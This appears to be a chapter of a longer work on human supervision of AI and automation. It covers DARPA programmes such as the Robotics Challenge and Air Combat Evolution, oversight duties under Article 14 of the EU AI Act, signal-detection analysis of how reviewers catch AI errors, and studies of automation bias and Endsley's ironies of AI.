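Many experiments on supervision and teaming have used a few dozen students and one simulated task. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has funded research for the US Department of Defense since 1958, can pay for larger tests. Its programme managers set a problem, pay universities and companies to do most of the research over a few years, and often hire a separate group to evaluate the results. Four of its programmes are relevant to supervision.

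| Programme | The person's job | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics Challenge (finals in 2015) | Operate a distant robot over a poor data link | Tasks completed, time taken, falls and other incidents |
| Explainable AI (2017–2021) | Decide or predict with an AI system's help | Understanding, predictions, decisions, preferences and trust |
| Air Combat Evolution (from 2019) | Manage a battle while AI flies the aircraft | Signs of trust, such as physiological responses |
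| Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (from 2020) | Work in a rescue team that an AI agent advises | Team performance and the effects of the advice |

The Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* and the Defense Science Board's 2012 criticism of levels of autonomy are advisory reports from other parts of the Defense Department, although people often group them with DARPA's programmes. Neither was an experiment. Endsley wrote the Air Force report, so its reliance on her model of SA doesn't show that DARPA adopted the model.

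### The Robotics Challenge

The Robotics Challenge was a competition to develop robots for disasters such as the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. DARPA wanted people without robotics expertise to be able to supervise such robots over slow, delayed and intermittent communication links. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), a Defense Department news report, describes 23 teams competing for $3.5 million in prizes. Each team had an hour to get its robot through eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. The operators sat in a control room and saw the course only through the robot's sensors.

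DARPA deliberately restricted the data link during parts of the course, but a line of 9,600 bits per second stayed open throughout. This line could send the angles of 30 joints, at 16 bits each, in 0.05 seconds, but a 50-kilobyte photograph took about 42 seconds. Operators could therefore know the robot's posture almost continuously but often had to work from an old picture of its surroundings.

Boston Engineering (2022), which led the evaluation team DARPA selected, describes how the better interfaces dealt with this. The software drew the robot's current posture inside the last three-dimensional scan of the room. Some teams also showed a "ghost" of the robot where it had been when that scan arrived, so the operator could see how far it had moved since. The team from IHMC, the Florida institute where Johnson and colleagues worked on coactive design, added virtual objects. Its operator placed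 a model of the valve wheel on the scan, and the robot then turned the real valve with very few new images.

These displays filled gaps with assumptions, as Endsley's default values do in a person's head, and they failed in the same way. If the robot had not moved as far as the software calculated, the screen could show it gripping the valve when the real valve was beside its hand. Boston Engineering recommended marking which parts of a display are known and which are estimated. The drone supervisor needed the same distinction when her planner used a dead sensor's last reading.

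*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared how each team controlled its robot with how well it performed. The researchers observed the control rooms of 20 of the 23 teams, broke each task into smaller actions, and recorded attempts, times and incidents. They concluded that teams did better when they balanced the work between operator and robot and gave the operator several combined views of the scene, each adjustable to a different angle.

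Using more autonomy did not reliably make teams more successful, although DARPA had restricted the communications link partly to encourage it. According to Boston Engineering, the top teams used markedly different amounts of autonomy. Of the interface techniques it compared, only simulating a movement before the robot carried it out had a statistically significant association with performance. Highly trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. The competition provided much less evidence about combining sensor data in one view, because 19 of the 20 teams did so in some form, leaving only one for comparison.

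A competition is also a poor experiment because teams choose their own robots. Robots with a stable base, such as wheels or tracks, took four of the top five places and failed on 2% of their attempts at the door, compared with 20% for robots that had to balance. Operators who don't have to worry about a fall can give more attention to the task, so a good robot can make its interface seem better than it is. However, the evaluators used lessons from the 2013 trials to predict scores in advance, and were within one point 71% of the time. The teams' predictions of their own scores were that close 45% of the time, and random guesses would have been that close 31% of the time.

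Operators were responsible for many of the failures. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected the teams' own accounts. Each of the top six teams had made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and his colleagues, who had entered a robot themselves, had expected the robots to be the main problem but came to think it was the operators, who were also the source of much of the good performance. The reports were voluntary, and engineers explaining a failure may notice an operator's mistake more easily than the design flaw that contributed to it.

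Their own two-legged robot never fell. They credited software that estimated unexpected forces on the robot's body and froze it when it seemed about to push itself over, which gave the operator time to work out what was wrong and intervene. Boston Engineering credited the cameras on the robot's knees, which let the operator check where each foot had landed. One robot's record is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Both features help the operator supervise the robot, the cameras by giving her more information and the automatic stop by giving her more time to understand a problem.

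An automatic stop also helps when nobody can intervene. During the finals, a robot called CHIMP lost contact with its operators while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues point out that the robot could easily have stopped the car by itself.

The evaluators explicitly used Endsley's model of situation awareness (SA). Boston Engineering classifies knowing what the objects around the robot are, and what the robot can do with them, as Level 2 SA. Driving the car required Level 3 because the operator moved the robot's hand and foot and had to predict how the car would respond. But the evaluators measured performance, not what operators knew, so the competition cannot show how much SA contributed to a score.

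It also made awareness easier to achieve than in a disaster. Teams knew the dimensions of the doors and valves in advance, and Boston Engineering notes that operators therefore had little Level 2 SA to acquire during the run. Many had practised for months on interfaces that they or their colleagues had built. One task each day was a surprise, announced the day before. On the second day, the task was to move a plug from one socket to another. The evaluators never saw a team try to pick up the plug after its robot dropped it. DARPA's hope that non-expert supervisors could control the robots was therefore largely untested.

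### Explainable AI

DARPA's next programme concerned systems that learn from data and whose output is hard to explain. Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, dates it from 2017 to 2021 and quotes its goal of helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had told possible bidders that a user should be able to answer questions such as why a system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, and when to trust it.

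These questions overlap with Endsley's list of what supervisors need to know about a machine because both address the same problem, but the programme based its psychology on the study of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha divided the work into building models that are easier to explain, designing interfaces for the explanations, and finding out what makes explanations effective for people. The development teams tested their systems on data analysis, where a user might decide whether to accept a label on an image, and on autonomy, where a user has to understand a machine that acts.

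In one of the user studies, Kamran Alipour and colleagues (2020) measured understanding by asking people to predict whether a program would answer questions about pictures correctly. Explanations made these predictions more accurate, especially when the program was wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs to predict well.

In the other study, Andrew Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University (2019) had 124 people watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game. One group got no explanation. Another saw which parts of the game had most influence on the agent, a third saw how much of each kind of reward it expected from each possible move, and a fourth saw both. Only the group that saw both had a significantly better mental model of the agent than the group with no explanation. Each kind of explanation is reasonable on its own, so a designer might have chosen only one and given users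 more to read without improving their understanding much.

In 2021 Gunning, Eric Vorm and two colleagues published a retrospective covering studies with about 12,700 participants. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but whether they performed better with them depended on the task. They didn't need the help on easy tasks, and explanations that took too much effort to interpret could hinder them. Explanations tended to be most useful when the AI was wrong, as Alipour and colleagues had found.

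The programme's size makes its cautious conclusions about performance more credible, but about 10,800 of the participants worked through the experiments without a researcher guiding them, many of them online. They had little to lose from a wrong decision and usually had time to read. The results are therefore good evidence about whether people can learn from an explanation, but much weaker evidence about whether a drone supervisor would read one with three minutes of battery left.

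An explanation can measurably improve users' decisions while making them worse supervisors of the system. Suppose a system sorts 100 images into two categories and gets 90 right. Users who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones accept 80% of all its answers and reverse the rest. They end up right on 72 of the images it got right and 2 of the images it got wrong, or 74 in total. A persuasive but uninformative explanation then leads them to accept 95%. They are now right on 86 images, but they correct only one in 20 of the system's errors, down from one in five.

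The same problem affects reported trust. The retrospective reports that letting users give the system advice, as well as receive explanations, significantly raised their trust. As with transparent displays, this improves supervision only if the system deserves the extra trust.

### Air Combat Evolution

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which began in 2019, focused mainly on trust. DARPA wanted pilots to leave close-range air combat, or dogfighting, to AI while they concentrated on directing a wider battle. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) quotes Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, calling dogfighting "a very important challenge case for the question of trust" because it is dangerous and hard to master.

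In August 2020, the winning program in a DARPA contest won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The result showed that the program was good at simulated combat, but gave little evidence of whether a pilot could rely on it. Defense News reports that the programs had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. This gave them an advantage over a human opponent who follows such rules.

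DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the AI software's first flights in a real aircraft, in December 2022. Four organisations loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and flew it against simulated opponents. The software behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and DARPA's *ACE* page confirms that in 2023 the AI flew against an F-16 with a human pilot.

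Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time, so they were on the loop. According to Edwards Air Force Base, they never had to do so during the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that officials would not disclose the AI's win-loss record, citing national security.

This is an impressive engineering result, but a small sample for judging safety. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights and none had needed an intervention, the true rate of necessary interventions could still be as high as about 13% per flight. (At that rate, 21 flights in a row would need no intervention about 5% of the time.) The safety pilots also had a different job from the one DARPA had in mind for future pilots. Their main task was to watch the AI and take over if something went wrong, whereas a pilot directing a battle would be more like the participants in the 1993 complacency study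 who had other tasks and missed failures.

DARPA separately studied how pilots divide their attention between supervising an AI and managing a battle. Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, with sensors in the cockpit recording their physiological responses. In 2021 Dan Javorsek, then the programme's manager, said researchers would also track where the pilots looked, so they could compare the time a pilot spent checking on the AI with the time spent on battle management. A safety pilot in the front seat operated the controls and flew the manoeuvres the AI called for, so that the pilot in the back experienced them as the AI's flying.

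These methods can reveal doubts about the AI that pilots don't report on a questionnaire, but the results are hard to interpret. A pilot who rarely looks up from the battle display may have well-founded trust in the AI, or may be complacent. A racing heart may come from distrust of the AI or from a hard turn. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary how well the AI flies and see whether pilots check it more often when it gets worse.

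DARPA seems to have seen the need, since it followed the L-29 flights with a simulator event in January 2023 on whether pilots and AI were "aligned" and planned further flights in the X-62A to study trust calibration. Its announcements describe these methods but give no results. ACE's public record therefore supports the claim that AI can fly a fighter in close combat under supervision, but not yet the claim that a busy pilot would notice when the AI was flying badly. This problem is ACE's only link to Endsley's work, as DARPA's accounts discuss trust rather than levels of SA.

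### Advisers that infer what people know

DARPA's page on Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) sets the goal of giving machines a "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others believe and intend from what they do. An agent was supposed to watch its human partners, infer their goals and "situational knowledge", predict what they would need, and act on the prediction. By July 2021, when Elliott and Sandberg (2021) described the programme to a National Academies workshop, its aims included automated coaching for teams.

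Researchers built a search-and-rescue exercise in the video game Minecraft. Three people searched a damaged building for victims, each with a different role, such as treating victims or clearing rubble, so they depended on one another. An AI agent could send them advice. For example, if the person clearing rubble found a victim and the medic then walked past the room, the agent might infer that the medic didn't know about the victim and tell only the medic.

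To do this, the agent needs to estimate each person's SA and where their understanding of the situation differs. The National Academies committee later called this a model of the teammate. DARPA instead wrote of shared mental models, a concept from research on human teams, and its description does not use Endsley's levels.

The advice had mixed effects. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports that messages helped performance when they gave objective information to the right person at the right time. Messages meant only to motivate people made the team perform worse. The first finding agrees with the earlier research on volunteering information in human teams. The second is consistent with Klein and colleagues' tenth challenge, controlling the cost of coordination, since a player can't search while reading encouragement.

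Both findings could partly reflect when the agents sent each kind of message. If an agent encourages teams that are already falling behind, encouragement will correlate with low scores even if it does no harm. Researchers can rule this out by having the agent withhold a random half of its messages and comparing what happens next with and without them. Comparing the agents with an adviser that sends useful facts on a fixed schedule would also show whether inferring people's beliefs helps more than just giving them more information.

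Minecraft makes the agent's job easier in one respect, because the game can record exactly where every player is and what they do. At a real disaster, an agent would have to rely on patchy radio traffic and would misjudge more often who knew what. DARPA meant its agents to handle noisy information and sudden changes, such as losing contact with a teammate, but players who receive bad advice in a game lose only points. In a control room, the supervisor would have to judge whether the adviser was right about the situation and about her. If it wrongly concludes that she knows about the headwind, it will say nothing, and she can't detect the mistake from its silence.

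A later DARPA programme, Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams, simulates the people as well. It is designed to use generative AI to create varied artificial teammates, so researchers can try many kinds of team without recruiting anyone. This could be a cheap way to discard bad designs early. It is less promising for studying the out-of-the-loop problem, because a simulated supervisor will grow complacent as real people do only if its makers have modelled complacency correctly, and they can check that only by testing real people.

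## Human oversight of AI decisions in law and research

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to recommend whether to approve or refuse each loan application. A credit officer reviews each recommendation, and she is in the loop because nothing happens until she signs. Unlike a pilot, she doesn't have to take control of an aircraft, and she can usually spend longer on a difficult file. But she is still a supervisor, because she has to notice when the system is wrong and act on it.

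Laws and research on AI call this work human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. An employee who happens to spot a mistake is not doing oversight in this sense. Somebody has to assign the work to a person, train them and give them enough time to do it.

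### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it do the things listed in this table. The last column compares each item with Endsley's levels.

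| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | SA it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations | None directly, because this is a mental model |
| 4(a) | Monitor its operation, and detect and address anomalies | Level 1 to see the sign, Level 2 to recognise it as an anomaly |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | Not SA of the case or the system, but knowledge of oneself |
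| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Level 2 |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Not SA but a power, which takes Level 2 to use well |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Not SA but a power, which takes Level 3 to use in time |

Almost everything on this list is knowledge of the machine, which Endsley calls agent SA. The credit officer also needs to know the applicant's income and debts, or she can't tell that a refusal is wrong. This knowledge is taskwork SA, which Article 14 leaves implicit.

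Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention projection, although the stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks that may emerge. This hardly matters for loans, because an overseer can review a refusal the next day. It matters much more for AI that controls a water supply, where an overseer who presses the stop button needs to have foreseen the problem and to know how halting the system will affect water pressure.

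Article 14 requires providers to enable people to understand the system, so a provider could comply while the person overseeing it understands very little. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that any particular overseer knows enough. This limit is partly sensible, because no law can order someone to be aware, and Dekker's example of prosecutors who treated lost situation awareness as negligence shows the danger of trying.

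Item 4(b) has attracted the most criticism. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that no one can show that an overseer relied too much on an AI system without knowing the right outcome. Oversight under Article 14 also covers fundamental rights, and the bank and the system's provider may disagree about what a fair decision is. They conclude that expert testimony is, for now, the only practical way to prove automation bias. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. If the bank expects its officer to clear 100 files in an eight-hour day, she has less than five minutes for each, even if she knows about automation bias.

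Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two people each wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 9% of them. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since both look at the same two faces. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

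Article 14 covers only part of what people mean by oversight. In a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that it concerns oversight by someone able to intervene while a system is in use. It does not cover later reviews, such as one prompted by an applicant's complaint. Private users have no duty to oversee the systems they use, and the obligations do not apply to systems intended only for a preparatory task. The bank might argue that this exception applied if its software only sorted applications into folders.

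None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. National Law Review gives credit assessment as an example of the first group and medical devices of the second. The recitals published by the Council of the EU mention delays in preparing the technical standards providers would use to comply. There is therefore no enforcement record to show how much an overseer must know before a system counts as "effectively overseen".

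### Knowledge as one condition of four

Some of the research on oversight tries to supply the missing definition. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person would need to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference. A credit officer whose objections nobody reads has only what they call a pseudo-option.
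- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to tell what to do and when.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose an action and carry it out. Someone too tired to concentrate lacks it, and so does someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk. A bonus for every loan approved might undermine this.

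Situation awareness is part of epistemic access, which also includes lasting knowledge of how the system works, what interventions exist, and sometimes what the law or social norms require. A test like SAGAT would therefore cover only part of epistemic access. It would not cover causal power, a separate condition that the drone supervisor who could not reach a manager failed to meet despite having the knowledge.

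More factors affect the overseer's knowledge than any other condition for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer, from stop buttons to exhaustion, and link 14 of them to epistemic access. These links are their judgements, not measurements. Some factors can both help and hinder. An officer who must justify her decisions may examine them more carefully, but if she has to file a report every time she overrides the system, she may approve a recommendation that she doubts.

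The four conditions can also affect each other. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. They did not necessarily know less, but someone with nothing to decide has little reason to find out more. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to the overseer's job and recommends stimulating work with some autonomy, partly to help overseers stay attentive.

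A weakness of the definition is that Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much causal power and knowledge are "sufficient" for a given context. If a bank concludes that its officer knew enough because nothing went wrong, the definition becomes circular, which was also Flach's complaint about SA. The bank can avoid this by listing in advance what the officer needs to know, as in a goal-directed task analysis. Another solution is to define effectiveness by results from the start. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), does this by requiring that human involvement have a real, positive effect on outcomes and not be merely symbolic.

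### Three demands and three layers

Sterz, Langer and others took these ideas to a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, from 29 June to 4 July 2025. Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers spent the week trying to establish a science of human oversight. The seminar's main product was a general framework, which 20 participants published in March 2026 as *Keeping an Eye on AI*. One of the 20 was Linda Onnasch, who led the meta-analysis on the lumberjack effect.

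Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and distinguish three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, which they explicitly link to SA, citing Endsley, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, people correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone well enough that person and AI together do better than either would alone.

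Most research on SA concerns handover. The credit officer's job is error detection, and her employer may believe it is getting synergy.

The framework also separates oversight into three layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient works in the real-time layer. A developer who watches for gradual changes in the system's accuracy and retrains it if necessary works in the systemic layer. A compliance officer who enforces regulations and contracts works in the third. One person can have more than one role, and people in each layer can pass problems to those in another.

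The layers matter because some faults cannot be seen in a single case. Suppose the bank's system refuses 24% of applicants from one district and 18% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Each refusal may look reasonable to the officer who reviews it, but an analyst who compares a year of decisions can see the difference without knowing anything about individual applicants. In Endsley's terms, the analyst's "volume of time and space" is a year of decisions in two districts rather than the single file the officer sees.

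According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring depends on whether the relevant signs are available and whether overseers detect and correctly interpret them. These preconditions closely resemble the first two levels of Endsley's error taxonomy, but much like Article 14, they have no separate counterpart to Level 3.

The group also wrote a template for documenting who oversees what, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template is useful in planning, but the exercise did not test whether people who use it catch more errors.

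### Hits, misses and false alarms

To count the errors that overseers catch, researchers borrow signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm.

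Suppose the bank's system produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The officer catches 70% of the wrong ones and also flags 5% of the correct ones. She therefore catches 14 errors, misses 6 and raises 49 false alarms (5% of 980), so only 14 of her 63 flags, or 22%, are right.

Two quantities describe her performance. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains them, *sensitivity* is how far apart wrong and correct outputs look to the overseer, and the *criterion* is where she draws the line between them. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate and *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

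*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

For the credit officer, *d*′ = 0.52 − (−1.64) = 2.17 and *c* = 0.56. The positive *c* means she leans towards accepting. The table compares her with officers who differ in one or both quantities.

| Officer | *d*′ | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Right decisions if she reverses every flagged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
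| Approves everything | – | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 |
| Rejects only when nearly certain | 2.17 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 983 |
| The original officer | 2.17 | 14 | 6 | 49 | 945 |
| Suspicious of everything | 2.17 | 18 | 2 | 184 | 814 |
| Same criterion, better information | 3.00 | 17 | 3 | 19 | 978 |

The original officer detects most of the machine's errors but fails at synergy, because the bank ends up with more wrong decisions than if it had used the machine alone. The officer who rejects only when nearly certain does slightly better than the machine alone, but misses three quarters of its errors. An employer that measures only overall accuracy would prefer the second officer, and might not notice that she provides hardly any oversight.

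Which officer is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Reversing 14 wrong outputs along with 49 correct ones is worthwhile only if a wrong output does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a needless reversal. The bank can reduce the harm from needless reversals by having a colleague re-examine flagged files instead of reversing them at once. This would require 63 second reviews, and the 49 false alarms would mostly just take up time.

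The table also shows why a warning about automation bias is a limited remedy. A warning can make the officer more suspicious, which shifts her criterion so that she has fewer misses but more false alarms. To reduce both, she needs something that helps her tell wrong outputs from correct ones, such as the payslip the system misread.

Improving the AI makes a reviewer's flags less reliable. If 2 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and her hit and false alarm rates stay the same, only about one flag in 37 will be right. In practice, her hit rate would probably fall too. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did.

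### How often overseers catch errors

Direct evidence suggests that people often fail to catch errors in AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

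Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The physicians diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the physicians who received unaltered advice. The trial was small, but it suggests that the kind of awareness in item 4(b) does not fully protect people.

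In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked at how advice changes people's judgement. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. A control group worked alone. Three groups received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw the recommendation alone, one saw it with an explanation, and one saw it with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

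Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme. The criterion was about 1.16 in the control group, 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. The group without recommendations stayed close to the control group, but averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group given only a recommendation.

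Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, because an employer who looked only at accuracy would not see it. However, people working alone had a criterion of 1.16, which means they were very reluctant to accept a theme, and advice moved them towards a neutral position. That move is harmful only where wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, as when a forensic analyst identifies a suspect. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles. Those who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but the same criterion, so Benk and Miller argue that expertise does not protect people from the shift. The experiment did not measure what share of the AI's errors people caught.

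In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task. If that pattern holds, each improvement in the AI makes it harder for an overseer to improve the result.

Some results are better than these averages. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system proceeds if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. Limiting people's choices to the set made people and system together more accurate on certain tasks. The method concentrates human effort on cases where the system is uncertain, but nobody reviews a wrong answer when it is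 the only one in the set.

### Endsley's ironies of AI

In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Endsley extended Bainbridge's argument about automation to systems that learn from data and described five ironies. She wrote it that spring, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

Endsley argued that AI is still not that intelligent because language models only rephrase what is in their data, sometimes invent facts, and lack the causal understanding needed to predict events or deal with new situations. Sensor-based AI struggled with noisy data, so she expected difficulties in tasks such as driving. She concluded that AI would not take over functions completely and would have to work with people. She repeated the claim in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, adding that AI has no common sense.

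This is mostly out of date as a description of the AI systems of 2026. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later systems are considerably stronger. Waymo's driverless cars are a counterexample to her doubts about driving. It is still true that models state falsehoods and that their mistakes don't follow human ideas of difficulty. A system may analyse a complicated set of accounts correctly and then misread a date. The case for oversight should therefore rest on how often and how badly a system fails at a particular job, rather than on a general claim that AI is unintelligent.

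*The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it.* A system that learns from data has no list of rules to read, and Endsley expected it to keep changing as it learned, so that users' mental models would go out of date. There are still no rules to read, but a typical language model does not retrain itself on each conversation. It changes mainly when its developer releases an update, so a user's mental model will go wrong suddenly. A credit officer who has learned over months that the system mishandles irregular incomes may keep correcting for that fault after an update has removed it.

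*The more capable the AI, the worse people compensate for its shortcomings.* People who know that their situation awareness (SA) is poor become careful and look for more information, but people judge their own SA badly. Endsley cites a 2023 study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their SA, while 45% reported more complacency. This irony concerns people more than technology, so better AI doesn't weaken it. But much of the evidence comes from drivers and others who have to act quickly. A reviewer with more time can follow a routine, such as reading the file before the recommendation, that doesn't depend on noticing when she has lost track.

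Endsley argued that the more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limitations and biases, because training data hide the biases even from developers, and because people start from the AI's recommendation and then look for evidence to support it. The shift that Benk and Miller found is consistent with this. The problem is greatest for someone who reviews one case at a time. An organisation can find some biases even in a completely opaque system by comparing its decisions across groups, as the analyst with a year of loan data did.

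The more naturally an AI communicates, the less able people are to judge its trustworthiness. People judge information by its source, its age and whether other information contradicts it, and a fluent answer can hide all of these. Endsley cites a test from early 2023 in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. Many chatbots now link to their sources, but this helps only readers who open the links, and false statements can still be surrounded by equally fluent prose.

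Endsley also warned that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to oversee it, as Bainbridge had feared for plant operators. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in Poland in 2025. Doctors at four centres found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of bowel examinations before they began using AI to help detect growths, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

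### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they rest on abilities people do not have. If people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, requiring them to do so makes nobody safer. It also does harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed system and answer its critics by pointing to the human who checks it, who then takes the blame when the system fails. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that poorly designed oversight can create an "illusion of control". Sterz and colleagues add that developers often build such systems to improve on human experts, who are then asked to supervise them.

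The evidence on how often overseers miss errors supports the first part of Green's argument, and the case of the original credit officer shows that review can even add errors. The second part is a prediction about how institutions behave, which experiments on reviewers can't confirm. The prediction also applies less to the AI Act than to a policy in which oversight is the only safeguard, because Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems and is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the others have been applied.

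The main reply to Green is that organisations can design and test oversight, and refuse to deploy a system if its oversight fails the test. Green's own remedy is similar: before adopting an algorithm, agencies would have to show evidence that people could do the proposed oversight, and submit that evidence to public review. The dispute is therefore mainly about what should happen when nobody has tested the oversight, rather than whether oversight can ever work. Green would withhold permission, whereas many existing policies assume that a person in the loop will be enough.

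The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society takes a position close to Green's for safety-critical uses. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* makes 11 recommendations. Developers would have to demonstrate, in realistic conditions and with representative users, that operators can detect the AI's failures and take over in time, even when distracted or less vigilant. The AI would have to show how reliable it is in the current situation, and operators would need new training after every update. The society also wants developers to be liable for how their systems perform, because it considers it wrong to hold users accountable for failures they can't foresee.

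This goes further than Article 14(4), which requires providers to enable oversight but does not specify a test of whether it works. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a practical choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which are expensive. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the bank's system has an override button and that the officer attended a course, but would not learn from this how many errors she catches.

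To measure a hit rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points, an auditor needs about 80 wrong outputs. At the natural rate of 20 in 1,000, the auditor would have to check the officer's work on about 4,000 files and have experts find the errors she missed. Planting errors would reduce this to a few hundred files, but people find errors more easily when there are more of them, so the result would overstate her usual hit rate. A bank could get a more realistic figure by planting a few errors each month in her ordinary work, provided that someone removes them before any applicant receives a decision.

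If an officer fails such a test, the bank does not always have to replace her or the system. It could show her the original documents, have her record her own view before she sees the recommendation, or restrict the system to types of application where its errors are rare or easy to spot. If none of this works, it can refuse to use the system. But officers deciding alone also make mistakes, so the bank should compare their performance with that of the system and its overseer on the same files.

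## Supervising many AI agents at once

The credit officer reviews one recommendation at a time, before it takes effect. An AI agent, by contrast, has tools that let it act on its own, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. It may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and one person can start several agents at once.

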